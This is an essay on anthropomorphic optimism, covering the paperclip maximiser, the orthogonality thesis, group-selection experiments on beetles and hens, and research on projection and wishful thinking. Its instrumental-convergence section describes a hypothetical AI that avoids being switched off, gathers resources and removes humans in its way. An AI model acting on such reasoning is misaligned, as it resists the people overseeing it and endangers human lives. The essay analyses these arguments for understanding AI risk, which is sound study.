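# Anthropomorphic optimism about alien and artificial optimisers

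## What is anthropomorphic optimism?

Anthropomorphic optimism is the mistake of predicting that a non-human process will produce the outcome the predictor wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, named it in his August 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. He and others have since made this criticism mostly of hopeful forecasts about very capable AI, though it applies equally to forecasts about evolution or an alien civilisation.

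A typical case involves an imagined AI, far cleverer than any human, whose only goal is to make paperclips. Asked what would become of humanity, someone answers that the AI would surely keep some humans around, because destroying them would be a waste. This answer assumes only that the AI is sensible, not that it is kind. But something is wasted only if it could have served a purpose, and the speaker has not said whose. People think a ruined city is a waste because they value cities. By the AI's standard, the waste is all the iron not yet made into paperclips, including the iron in human blood. The speaker has judged what counts as waste by their own values and attributed that judgement to a machine that does not share them.

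In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) borrows an illustration of the same mistake from Yudkowsky. Pulp science fiction magazines used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than the monster, because it need not have any of the motives we would expect in an evolved alien. Such an alien would probably have motives related to food, injury, predators or offspring, and a social one might also resent free-riders or care about its reputation.

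### Optimisers and their rankings

An optimiser is any process that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some criterion, whether or not it thinks. A person planning a holiday is an optimiser, and so is natural selection, which fills a population with whichever genes leave the most copies. An optimiser's preference ordering is its ranking of possible outcomes from most to least preferred.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky proposed using such a ranking to measure an optimiser's strength. His method counts all the possible outcomes, then counts those that rank at least as high as the actual one. The smaller the second number is relative to the first, the more precisely the optimiser has hit its target. If a room can be arranged in a million ways, and only ten of them (including the present one) suit the owner at least as well as the present one, the owner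 has hit a target of one in a hundred thousand. The calculation requires choosing whose ranking to use, since the tidy room that ranks high for the owner may rank no higher than many other arrangements for the cat.

Agents that plan have final goals, which they want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want because they help to achieve a final goal. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives the example of an AI that mines ore to make paperclips. The AI cares about mining only as a source of raw material, and would give it up if it no longer helped to make paperclips.

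A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. Although he lists "general wisdom" among the relevant abilities, he warns that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. His example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. In his scenario, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

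Yudkowsky wrote of a machine devoted to "an infinite number of paperclips" on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, and nobody has settled which of them thought of the example first. They seem to have meant different things by it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. According to the entry *paperclip maximizer* on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, Yudkowsky meant that designers could give an AI some other goal and find that it had internally developed one that looks arbitrary to humans. On that reading, the example holds even if nobody would ever ask a superintelligence for paperclips. Paperclips suited the example, according to the same entry, because people have no strong feelings about them.

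### What intelligence leaves open

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. It is the usual reply to the many people who find it hard to believe that a machine clever enough to rebuild a planet would go on wanting something so pointless. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he points out that this skill can serve any end. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may have no room for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

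Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses a thought experiment to make the idea easier to accept. If aliens offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would do the necessary science and still grow food in the meantime. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, and wanting paperclips would not make it worse at answering them. The weak form of the thesis holds only that some such agent exists among all the possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own nature.

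The paperclip maximiser therefore has no opinion, right or wrong, about the worth of human life. Yudkowsky writes that when it takes a person apart for materials, it is acting on a different ranking of outcomes, based only on the number of paperclips. Telling it that humans are precious would only inform it of what humans value, which it might already know and could perhaps exploit.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, though people on both sides often read more into it. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Yudkowsky states it as the claim that, for any such goal, at least one superintelligent agent pursuing it could exist, and he supports it partly by pointing to the vast number of possible minds. That is a fair argument that such agents could exist, but it doesn't show how likely they are, because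 engineers do not pick minds at random. So the thesis rebuts the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but leaves open whether the AI systems people build will be kind, indifferent or something in between. In the same paper, Bostrom also judges that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values, but this is a separate claim about engineering and needs separate evidence. Some philosophers dispute the thesis itself. Petersen, for example, thinks that an AI which had to learn a complex goal might reason its way to ethics.

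The case for worry needs a second premise, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. It holds that some instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal. A switched-off AI can't make paperclips or calculate digits of pi, and more matter and energy would help with either task. Most final goals therefore give a capable agent a reason to survive and gather resources, and to remove humans who stand in the way. Bostrom mentions conditions that weaken these reasons, such as equally strong rivals or a lack of efficient technology for expansion. Agents with the same instrumental goals can still have different final goals. When a reader of the 2008 essay suggested that many minds might converge on objective values, Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximiser and a cheesecake maximiser would both want to survive and own the universe, and that each would prefer the other dead.

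### The open form and the disguised form

Yudkowsky describes the mistake in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. A person ranks the possibilities by his own preference ordering, picks one near the top, and ends up predicting it. But the process he is predicting does not choose by that ordering, so his prediction will fail unless the process's own ordering happens to agree with his on the point in question.

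A forecaster's own ordering may be a poor guide even to other people. Yudkowsky had written that a tribe short of food would think of limiting births and would never think of having many children and eating some of them. A commenter objected that human societies in that position had often enslaved their neighbours, and that Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about human beings. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only what would occur to his reader, and conceded that anthropomorphism is often a projection of the rich modern world. I think the objection applies more to the word "human" than to the idea, because the ordering that distorts a forecast is the forecaster's own.

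In its open form the mistake is easy to see: I would do it this way, so it will do it this way. Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary biologist who expects evolution to produce predators that hold back from breeding when prey is scarce, because that is how he would design a predator. (Real biologists did predict such restraint, for other stated reasons, and beetles in a later laboratory experiment took to eating eggs and larvae instead.)

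Few people defend the open form once someone points it out, but Yudkowsky complains that they seldom start again from nothing. Instead, they drop the premise that the optimiser thinks as they do, keep the conclusion, and supply a new reason for it. The biologist now argues that restrained predators will leave more descendants, and the AI optimist argues that any sufficiently advanced mind must arrive at the same policy. This is the disguised form, which is harder to catch because the new reason is about the optimiser and may be respectable. The only clue may be that they held the conclusion before they had the new reason.

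Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeat the complaint in one of the book's online supplements, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They say people begin with a pleasant outcome and then invent reasons an AI would want it. They recommend asking first what the AI wants, then how it could get more of that efficiently, and only then what happens to humans. The advice is good whatever one thinks of their conclusions, because it makes people consider unpleasant outcomes before they settle on one they like.

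One version of the argument from waste is at least an attempt to follow this advice. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay that its author labels speculative, starts from the maximiser's own interests. A paperclip maximiser may one day meet a rival in space, such as a screwdriver maximiser. To win, it must understand the world as well as it can. Simulations only work out the consequences of what it already knows, so it needs real complexity to learn from, and human civilisation is the richest known source. Destroying humanity would therefore destroy training data, "an act of self sabotage". Here "waste" means a loss of paperclips, and the argument doesn't visibly depend on the speaker's affection for humans.

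It is harder to say whether the essay's argument tacitly relies on anthropomorphic optimism. Its evidence that powerful agents come to value complexity consists of things humans do, such as protecting the Nicobar islanders from contact and sterilising Mars probes. This evidence comes from a single species, the one whose preferences are suspected of shaping the argument. A commenter also asked how likely it was that, of all possible arrangements of molecules, a flourishing society of happy humans would be the best source of new patterns. The author answered that interference would contaminate the data. Calling the author an optimist would not settle this dispute, which is about information and what it takes to get it.

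### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "the AI would not kill us" may hold any of three different beliefs. The first is that the optimiser would share human values, and so would want people to flourish for the same reasons that people do. The second is that it would spare humans for its own reasons, perhaps because they were useful to it or because it had struck a bargain with someone who cared about them. The third is that people can build an AI to care about humans.

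Animals show that being useful is different from being cared about. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares recalls that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the horses that survive without an economic use do so because some humans like having them around. Even while animals are useful, they may not live well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farms keep enormous numbers of hens for their eggs, often in miserable conditions, and that pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about the hens themselves. Even a successful argument that an AI would find humans useful would show only that some humans would exist.

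Each belief also needs its own kind of evidence. Whether an optimiser would share human values depends on how minds acquire their values. Whether it would spare humans anyway depends on its incentives and its alternatives, and whether people can make it care is an engineering question. The paperclip maximiser is defined as having paperclips as its only final goal, which settles the first question, and someone has already failed to make it care, so only its incentives are left to argue about. With a real AI all three questions are open, and a pessimist about one need not be a pessimist about the others. Yudkowsky himself treats the possibility of building a nice AI as a consequence of the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's 2003 paper recommends giving a superintelligence friendliness as its top goal, because a mind with that goal would not want to lose it.

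Yudkowsky's essay comes close to suggesting that the details of an optimist's reasoning hardly matter, because the reasoning began with optimism and ended with it. That may be a sensible guide to how much to trust the optimist, but it does not show that the conclusion is false, because wanting something to be true does not make it untrue. When a reader despaired that every human mind was tainted by such bias, Yudkowsky replied, "And yet somehow, bridges stay up." Engineers badly want their bridges to stand, but their forecasts are still good because someone who wanted the bridge to fall would calculate the same load. An argument that a powerful optimiser would spare humanity has to be checked in a similar way, by examining each premise rather than the motives of the person who offers it.

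## What happened when biologists expected evolution to choose as people would?

Yudkowsky's main example of the disguised form comes from biology. In his 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he writes that before 1966 serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, often held that predators limit their own breeding so as not to eat all their prey. The American biologist George Williams attacked the idea in 1966, and it never recovered in that form. Even Goodnight, who defends selection among groups, counts Wynne-Edwards's account of how animals regulate their numbers among the "dismal failures" of its kind in *Multilevel selection* (2005).

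### The argument for restraint

*Levels of Selection*, a set of university lecture notes (Sinervo, 1997), lays out Wynne-Edwards's argument. Animals that breed without limit may strip their food supply and die out. Suppose a species lives in many separate groups, and in some of them the animals carry genes that make them breed less. Those groups will go extinct less often, and they can send out colonists to settle land that extinct groups have left empty. Restraint could then spread through the species even though each restrained animal leaves fewer young than an unrestrained neighbour. This is group selection, meaning natural selection that acts through differences in the survival or reproduction of whole groups.

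The biologists were right that some animals limit how many young they have. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that elephants and lions have few young at a time, and that rabbits under stress reabsorb their fetuses. Yudkowsky answered that Williams had dealt with such cases. A bird that lays four large eggs may raise more surviving chicks than one that lays eight small ones, in which case ordinary selection among individuals favours the smaller clutch. Restraint in Wynne-Edwards's sense instead requires an animal to end up with fewer descendants than it could have had.

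Williams and other critics objected that such a group is open to cheats. If some foxes leave rabbits uneaten, other foxes will eat those rabbits and raise more cubs. A single unrestrained fox, whether born into the group or arriving from outside, is enough to start the process. The critics added that this happens quickly, because foxes are replaced every generation while a group may last for many. By the time a greedy group has starved, its genes may already have spread to a neighbouring restrained group.

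Williams also proposed a rule, quoted by Goodnight, that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows that it is not enough. Under this rule, a biologist may appeal to the good of the group only after explanations at the level of the individual have failed. Selection on individuals can explain small clutches, so the rule excludes a group explanation for them.

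### What restraint has to pay for

The critics' point can be put as an inequality. Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C / B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal that practises it, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbour. A neighbour here is any animal that benefits. Costs and benefits are in units of reproductive success, which for foxes means roughly the number of surviving cubs.

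Relatedness matters because the gene for restraint gains only when the cubs that eat the spare rabbits carry it too. If neighbours are no more likely to carry the gene than any other fox in the species, F_ST is zero and the gene cannot spread, however many extra cubs the neighbours raise. If F_ST is 0.05, a fox that gives up one cub must enable its neighbours to raise more than twenty extra cubs for the gene to spread. In an ordinary year, the food that one cub would have eaten will feed about one other cub. The ratio could come close to twenty only if restraint prevented a severe famine.

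The condition for altruism is easier to meet among close relatives. The benefit need only exceed four times the cost for half-siblings, whose relatedness is 0.25, and twice the cost for full siblings. Sinervo describes an experiment in which David Pfennig raised tiger salamander larvae, which sometimes eat one another, in tubs with full siblings, half-siblings or strangers. Cannibalism was most common among strangers and least common among full siblings, as we would expect from these thresholds.

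Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, and an all-altruist group does twice as well as an all-selfish one. Altruists and selfish animals both persist when groups have 25 members and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. The altruists disappear if the group size rises to 50 or the fitness loss to 6%. For a loss above 10%, he puts the group size at which altruism can persist at about five. In this one model, small changes in conditions can eliminate altruism.

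Conditions like these do sometimes occur in nature. Some mice carry a gene variant called the t-allele, which a male with one copy passes on in 85 to 95% of his sperm instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile. Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should reach a frequency of about 0.70 in the population, but the observed figure was 0.36. Sinervo's explanation is that mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and when both are sterile the group leaves no young, so its copies of the variant are lost. The mechanism Wynne-Edwards relied on was therefore plausible, but it needed small groups and heavy losses, and he had applied it to animals for which nobody had shown either.

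### Wade's flour beetles

About ten years after Williams's attack, Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in a laboratory. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) describes his work on a flour beetle that breeds quickly and can live in small separate populations. Every 37 days he selected among the populations by their number of adults, favouring those with many adults in one treatment and those with few in another. In a control series he did not select among populations, so that he could see what selection among individual beetles would do by itself.

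The populations responded within three or four generations. In the control series, the average fell from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine intervals. After nine rounds, the populations Wade had selected for being large averaged 178 adults, and those he had selected for being small averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

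Yudkowsky tells only the second half of this. In his version, Wade repeatedly selected populations for low numbers, and the adults came to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than breeding less and living in peace with plenty to eat, as readers might have hoped. Wade does attribute the differences between treatments partly to changes in cannibalism, and Goldsby and colleagues report that it rose in the lines selected for small populations.

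Yudkowsky's summary is too simple, however. Wade also lists changes in fecundity, development time and body weight, so selection for small populations affected breeding as well as cannibalism. Fecundity is the trait closest to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

The detail about female larvae is harder to trace. Yudkowsky repeats it in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, with a footnote to Wade's 1976 paper. Wade's abstract mentions cannibalism but not the victims' sex, and Goldsby and colleagues don't mention their sex either in their account of the experiment, so the detail is best treated as unconfirmed. The case doesn't depend on it, though it has probably helped make the story memorable. Retellings of the experiment do sometimes differ from the original. For example, Sinervo's notes say that Wade raised beetles at high and low density and picked the groups that kept up a high output, which is not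 the design Wade describes.

Yudkowsky leaves out the treatment in which Wade selected for large populations. Goldsby and colleagues point out that a cannibal gains an advantage over the other beetles in its population, but a population of cannibals tends to be small. That may partly explain why the control populations shrank. If so, selection among individuals worked with Wade's selection for small populations and against his selection for large ones. The populations selected for large size ended with more than three times as many adults as the controls, and their beetles ate fewer of each other's young. They are therefore the experiment's clearest sign of group selection overcoming individual advantage.

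It is also debatable how far the experiment tests Wynne-Edwards's theory. He supposed that groups of restrained animals would outlast others because they did not run out of food. Wade selected directly on the number of adults, so a population could succeed by being small for any reason, including the death of its young. The result is good evidence about what selection for small groups can produce, but whether wild predators restrain themselves is a question for field observation. Yudkowsky says that field observations did more than the mathematics to settle the matter, because they showed that predators did not restrain themselves and that their populations often crashed.

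### Muir's hens

William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, used group selection in poultry breeding. Hens in shared cages can injure and kill each other by pecking, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a breeding programme that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each family of hens, all with the same father, in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family as breeding stock. For comparison, he housed hens from an unselected line one to a cage.

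In the second generation, 68% of the selected hens died within a year. By the sixth, only 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among the unselected hens that had no cage-mates to attack them. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Muir was most surprised by how quickly survival improved, with most of the gain coming by the third generation. He concluded that group selection might have made beak-trimming unnecessary.

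Because the unselected hens lived alone, the comparison does not show how many of them would have died in shared cages by the sixth generation, and some of the fall in deaths might reflect better conditions. But only a very large change in conditions could explain a drop of this size, and the close match with the solitary hens suggests that deaths from living together had nearly stopped.

The hens also fit the inequality well. Birds with the same father are at least half-sisters, so the benefit of leaving a cage-mate alone had to be only about four times the cost. Muir's procedure also raised that benefit. In an ordinary programme, which selects the best individual layers, a hen that did well at her neighbours' expense would have gone on to breed. In Muir's, she lowered the record of her cage, on which her own family's selection depended.

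People like this result better than the beetle result. The hens were still in cages, but far fewer of them died, and the farmer had more eggs to sell.

### How far group selection has come back

Many biologists now speak of multilevel selection, natural selection acting at two or more levels at once, for example on individual hens and on whole cages of hens. Its defenders have strong laboratory evidence. Goodnight lists a dozen studies, on organisms including beetles, cress plants, rats, chickens and microbes, and every one found a significant response to selection among groups. The responses were larger than the older models suggest.

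He gives two explanations for this. Many of the models assumed that survivors from all the successful groups mix before forming new groups, which removes much of the difference between groups each time. Wade had kept his groups intact, so differences could build up over the generations. The models also assumed that each gene has a fixed effect regardless of which other individuals its carrier lives with, but the size of a beetle population depends heavily on how the beetles treat one another.

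Goodnight tested the importance of such interactions with communities of two flour beetle species. He selected whole communities for traits such as the population size of one species, and the traits changed in response. The differences between his selected lines disappeared when he separated the species, and the differences in population size did not return when he paired one of the selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The response had depended on a genetic relationship between the two species, and selection on individuals within either species could not have acted on that relationship.

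This affects the inequality too. Relatedness usually measures kinship, but Goodnight argues that what matters is the share of variation between groups, and that kinship is only one of the things that can raise it. He adds that a trait can be more heritable at the group level than at the individual level, in which case altruism can evolve even against stronger selection for selfishness. The twenty-to-one ratio is therefore a fair illustration but not a general rule for foxes. Someone who estimates F_ST from kinship alone may overestimate the ratio that altruism needs to evolve.

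The largest recent survey is Marín, Clark and colleagues' *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026). According to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026), they screened nearly 3,000 articles, excluded theoretical models and opinion pieces, and found 280 studies that documented selection at more than one level. Of these, 199 appeared between 2012 and 2024. Wade, who co-wrote the survey, says it covers his own experiments, those of his students and work that they influenced.

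A count like this establishes that selection among groups happens in both the field and the laboratory. It can't show how often, because the authors counted only studies that found it, and they accept that some negative results probably went unpublished. Individual studies can also be hard to interpret. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, a study of cereal crops, had no control groups bred from the same starting stock, so the researchers say they cannot firmly attribute their results to group selection.

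Sceptics now argue mainly that selection like Wade's and Muir's rarely happens in nature. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small and their members closely related, when groups seldom exchange members, and when no survivor of a failed group breeds in a new one. An experimenter can impose this combination, but most biologists think it is too rare in nature to explain much cooperation, though the debate continues.

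Yudkowsky accepts much of the revival. He grants that any calculation that ignores neighbourhood structure will be wrong, and that the evolution of ways to punish cheats would "change the game entirely". Neither concession is enough to support the claim that predators evolve restraint, and the modern defenders whose work is relevant to that claim do not argue for it.

### What would have predicted the results

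Anyone who expected group selection to produce the outcome people like best would have been right about Muir's hens but wrong about the beetle populations Wade selected for small size. They would have predicted better by looking at what each procedure favoured. Beetle populations that ate their young had fewer adults when Wade counted them, which made them more likely to be selected. A cage of hens that killed each other laid fewer eggs, so Muir did not select it. The populations Wade selected for large size fit the same pattern, since cannibalism would have reduced their number of adults.

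Someone who knew exactly what Wade was selecting for could have confidently predicted smaller populations, but would have had to guess at the mix of cannibalism, lower fecundity and slower or faster development that produced them. Yudkowsky calls the cannibalism "massively obvious in retrospect", though most outcomes are easier to see after the fact.

The case is weaker evidence of how the biologists came to be wrong. Yudkowsky says that they began with a beautiful picture of nature in balance and then looked for a mechanism, which is why they never thought of cannibalism, but he quotes none of them to support this. Wynne-Edwards published his theory in 1962, two years before William Hamilton's papers gave a full mathematical treatment of how an animal's loss weighs against its relatives' gain, depending on how closely they are related. Without that mathematics, a biologist with no attachment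 to harmony might have made the same mistake.

The experiments support the claim that human preference is a poor predictor of what an alien process will produce, but not the stronger claim that such a process always produces something horrible. Selection among groups made one set of animals more cannibalistic and two others less deadly to their own kind. To argue that an indifferent AI would be as bad for humans as Wade's selection was for beetle larvae, a pessimist has to say what the AI is aiming at and why human deaths would help it achieve that aim.

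## Why do people make this mistake, and why does it survive correction?

Yudkowsky traces the biologists' error to the way people come up with ideas. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* he describes the brain as a search process that looks for options its owner would rank highly. Most real problems have a vast number of possible answers, nearly all of them useless. The brain could never consider them all, so it goes straight to where good answers are likely to be, and most of the bad ones never come to mind.

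### How the search leaves options out

Yudkowsky gives the example of a tribe that expects to run short of food. Someone looking for a solution might propose that each couple have only one child until the shortage is over. Nobody proposes hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off their own toes. Anyone could see that these ideas were bad, but nobody thinks of them in the first place. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a plan in which every couple has as many children as it can and the adults then hunt and eat other couples' children.

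Suppose the same person tries to predict how natural selection will change predators that are running short of prey. His only way of searching for ideas returns the sort of thing he would choose himself, such as smaller litters or a move to new territory. He may know that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and he may test each idea fairly against that standard. But he can only test the ideas he has, so if eating the neighbours' young would leave more descendants than any of them, he will get the wrong answer without having made a mistake at any step he was aware of.

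Natural selection acts on whatever mutations arise, regardless of whether or when a human would think of them. Yudkowsky judges restraint and cannibalism to be about equally simple as mutations, so neither is more likely to appear first, and cannibalism then spreads faster. A paperclip maximiser does plan, so it would consider its options in some order, but it would presumably start with those likely to produce the most paperclips.

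The commenter who accused Yudkowsky of being too optimistic about human beings had found an option that Yudkowsky's own search missed. J Thomas added that societies which enslaved their neighbours also kept the slaves from having children. He contrasted them with China, which limited births among its own people and, in his view, had to try to be fair because it officially had no outsiders to enslave. He guessed that Yudkowsky, being a good man, had assumed that others would look for something fair and so missed the option of slavery.

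Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only what would occur to his reader. This defends the example but changes the theory a little. The essay calls the preference ordering "innate", yet enslaving the neighbours evidently came to mind easily in some societies and does not in others, so what a person thinks of must depend a good deal on upbringing and circumstances. If so, the mistake can be partly corrected, since someone who has read enough history will think of more options.

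Yudkowsky's account of the search is plausible, but he supports it with an invented tribe and his inference about what the biologists were thinking. Psychologists have tested several similar claims, though none of the experiments below recorded which options people failed to think of.

### Using oneself as the model

People treat their own choices as a guide to what others will choose. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed estimated, on average, that 62% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

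It is less clear that the students were irrational. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, describe an objection by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that one's own choice is evidence, even though it is a sample of one. If a student has no idea how many people would wear the sign, and thinks every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, he should estimate 50% before consulting his own reaction. By Bayes's rule, finding that he would agree should raise his estimate to 67%, and finding that he would refuse should lower it to 33%. The Stanford students' estimates were close to both figures.

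Krueger and Clement looked for projection beyond what this reasoning justifies. They had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, then estimate how many adults would agree with each. For every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Students also tended to overestimate how many people shared their views. This bias was modest, with an average correlation of 0.16.

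Dawes's defence depends on belonging to the group one is predicting. A Stanford student's own reactions are evidence about other Stanford students, but a human is not a typical member of the set of possible optimisers, so a human's reactions are very weak evidence of what a paperclip maximiser would do. The habit of predicting others from oneself works well among people but could mislead them badly about an AI.

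People may project less onto machines than Yudkowsky supposes. In an earlier experiment that Krueger and Clement describe, people projected too much when they judged the general population or their own sex, but not when they judged groups they did not belong to. People might treat machines as outsiders too.

People see human motives in very unlikely places. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 women undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and she still called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story.

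Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people and say what kind of person each one was. All but one described the large triangle in terms such as aggressive, bad-tempered or domineering. Half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. The researchers had arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase, so these descriptions are not surprising, and the women could describe a triangle as a bully without believing that it was one. Still, this is anthropomorphism without optimism, because the viewers drew on what they knew about people, including unpleasant people, and did not expect the triangle to behave as they would have liked.

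In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand or predict something, and when they want company. An experiment by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, summarised in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, provides some evidence for the second of these factors. Participants read descriptions of gadgets and anthropomorphised the unpredictable ones more than the predictable ones. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists voice, gestures and a human shape among the features of robots that encourage people to reason about them by analogy with themselves.

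An AI that talks fluently and often surprises its users should score high on the first two factors. But the theory predicts when people will attribute human motives to something, not whether those motives will be kind. It would explain a fear of vengeful or jealous AI as well as it explains optimism.

### Does wanting an outcome make people expect it?

The optimistic half of the mistake needs its own evidence that wanting an outcome makes people expect it, and surveys provide little. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. But Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that some voters may have come to like the candidate they expected to win, or the same news may have shaped both what they wanted and what they expected. Krizan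 and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers had varied which outcome people would want.

Most of these experiments used packs of cards. Participants learned what share of the cards were marked and whether drawing a marked card would win or lose them something, then made a forecast. When they gave a yes-or-no answer, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high if they wanted it as if they did not. When they estimated how likely the outcome was, wanting it made almost no difference, with an average effect of 0.01 on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. For events that are not pure chance, such as competitions, the effect on likelihood judgements was 0.20, but it varied a lot between the few studies available. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), a later article by the same authors, called the direct evidence "at best, mixed".

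Their preferred explanation is that people guess what they hope is true. Someone who thinks a card has an even chance of being marked still has to answer yes or no, and may as well give the answer they prefer, even though they don't think it more likely. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found support for part of this in six studies, most using toy car races. Giving people a reason to want one car to win affected their predictions more when the two cars looked equally fast. Adding bumps and obstacles, which made the races more random, had no consistent effect.

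In nearly all of this research, the experimenter told participants the possible outcomes. The null result for probabilities is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's account of the search, in which people go wrong before they start weighing likelihoods. But it counts against his broader description of optimism as ranking the possibilities by preference and then predicting one near the top, because people who are given the possibilities and asked to assign probabilities to them mostly do not do this.

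Fear may distort judgement more than hope does. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, people saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, whatever the person answered. People were less accurate when the pattern was the threatening one, as if they preferred not to have seen it. The same thing happened when the threat was a loss of money, and the effect was stronger when the patterns were hard to read. When the money was a possible gain instead, wishful thinking disappeared and people leaned towards pessimism.

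Human extinction is more like the shock than like a winning card, and the evidence about what a superintelligence would want is hard to interpret. Krizan and Windschitl also suspect that people restrain their hopes when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. Nobody can check a forecast about a superintelligence until one exists. These are reasons to expect some wishful thinking about AI, though misjudging a pattern seen for a fraction of a second is very different from holding a view for years and defending it in print.

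### Why people keep the conclusion

Yudkowsky complains that corrected optimists keep their conclusion and replace the argument for it, but he bases this on his own conversations with them and gives no figures. There are exceptions, including Yudkowsky himself, who gave up an early optimism about superintelligence. Roko, the reader who had suggested that many minds might converge on objective values, wrote that he was reassessing what those values might be and would try not to rationalise the ones he already held. He still thought such values might exist, so Yudkowsky could count him as either an example of the pattern or an exception to it.

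Yudkowsky explains the habit with a story about human evolution. Our ancestors lived in groups where politics could be fatal. A man who wanted his rival Uglak dead did better if he could persuade the others that the good of the tribe required it, and Uglak needed to persuade them that their moral code required sparing him. People argue more persuasively for what they honestly believe, so selection favoured those who sincerely believed that other people's goals, properly understood, called for whatever they themselves wanted.

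In a tribe such arguments could work, because the listeners might change their minds. Natural selection has no mind, so the biologists' argument that foxes would be fitter if they bred less could not affect any fox. Unlike natural selection, an AI could follow the argument, but a paperclip maximiser would change its plans only if it learned from the argument how to get more paperclips.

Two readers, Michael Vassar and a commenter called Hopefully Anonymous, doubted that honest believers usually have an advantage in persuasion. Vassar asked for evidence and said that research on deception suggested otherwise, because most people detect lies about as well as they would by guessing. If listeners cannot tell liars from believers, there is less reason to think evolution favoured sincere belief.

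Later experiments partly answer the doubt. In a 2020 post on the blog *Imperfect Cognitions*, researchers reported that they had manipulated people's confidence in their own performance, and that greater confidence made them more persuasive, through both their words and their manner. This can be true even if listeners are very bad at spotting lies, because they may be responding to confidence. However, confidence in one's performance differs from belief in a cause. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the economist Peter Schwardmann still planned to study whether confidence in a position helps persuade others of it.

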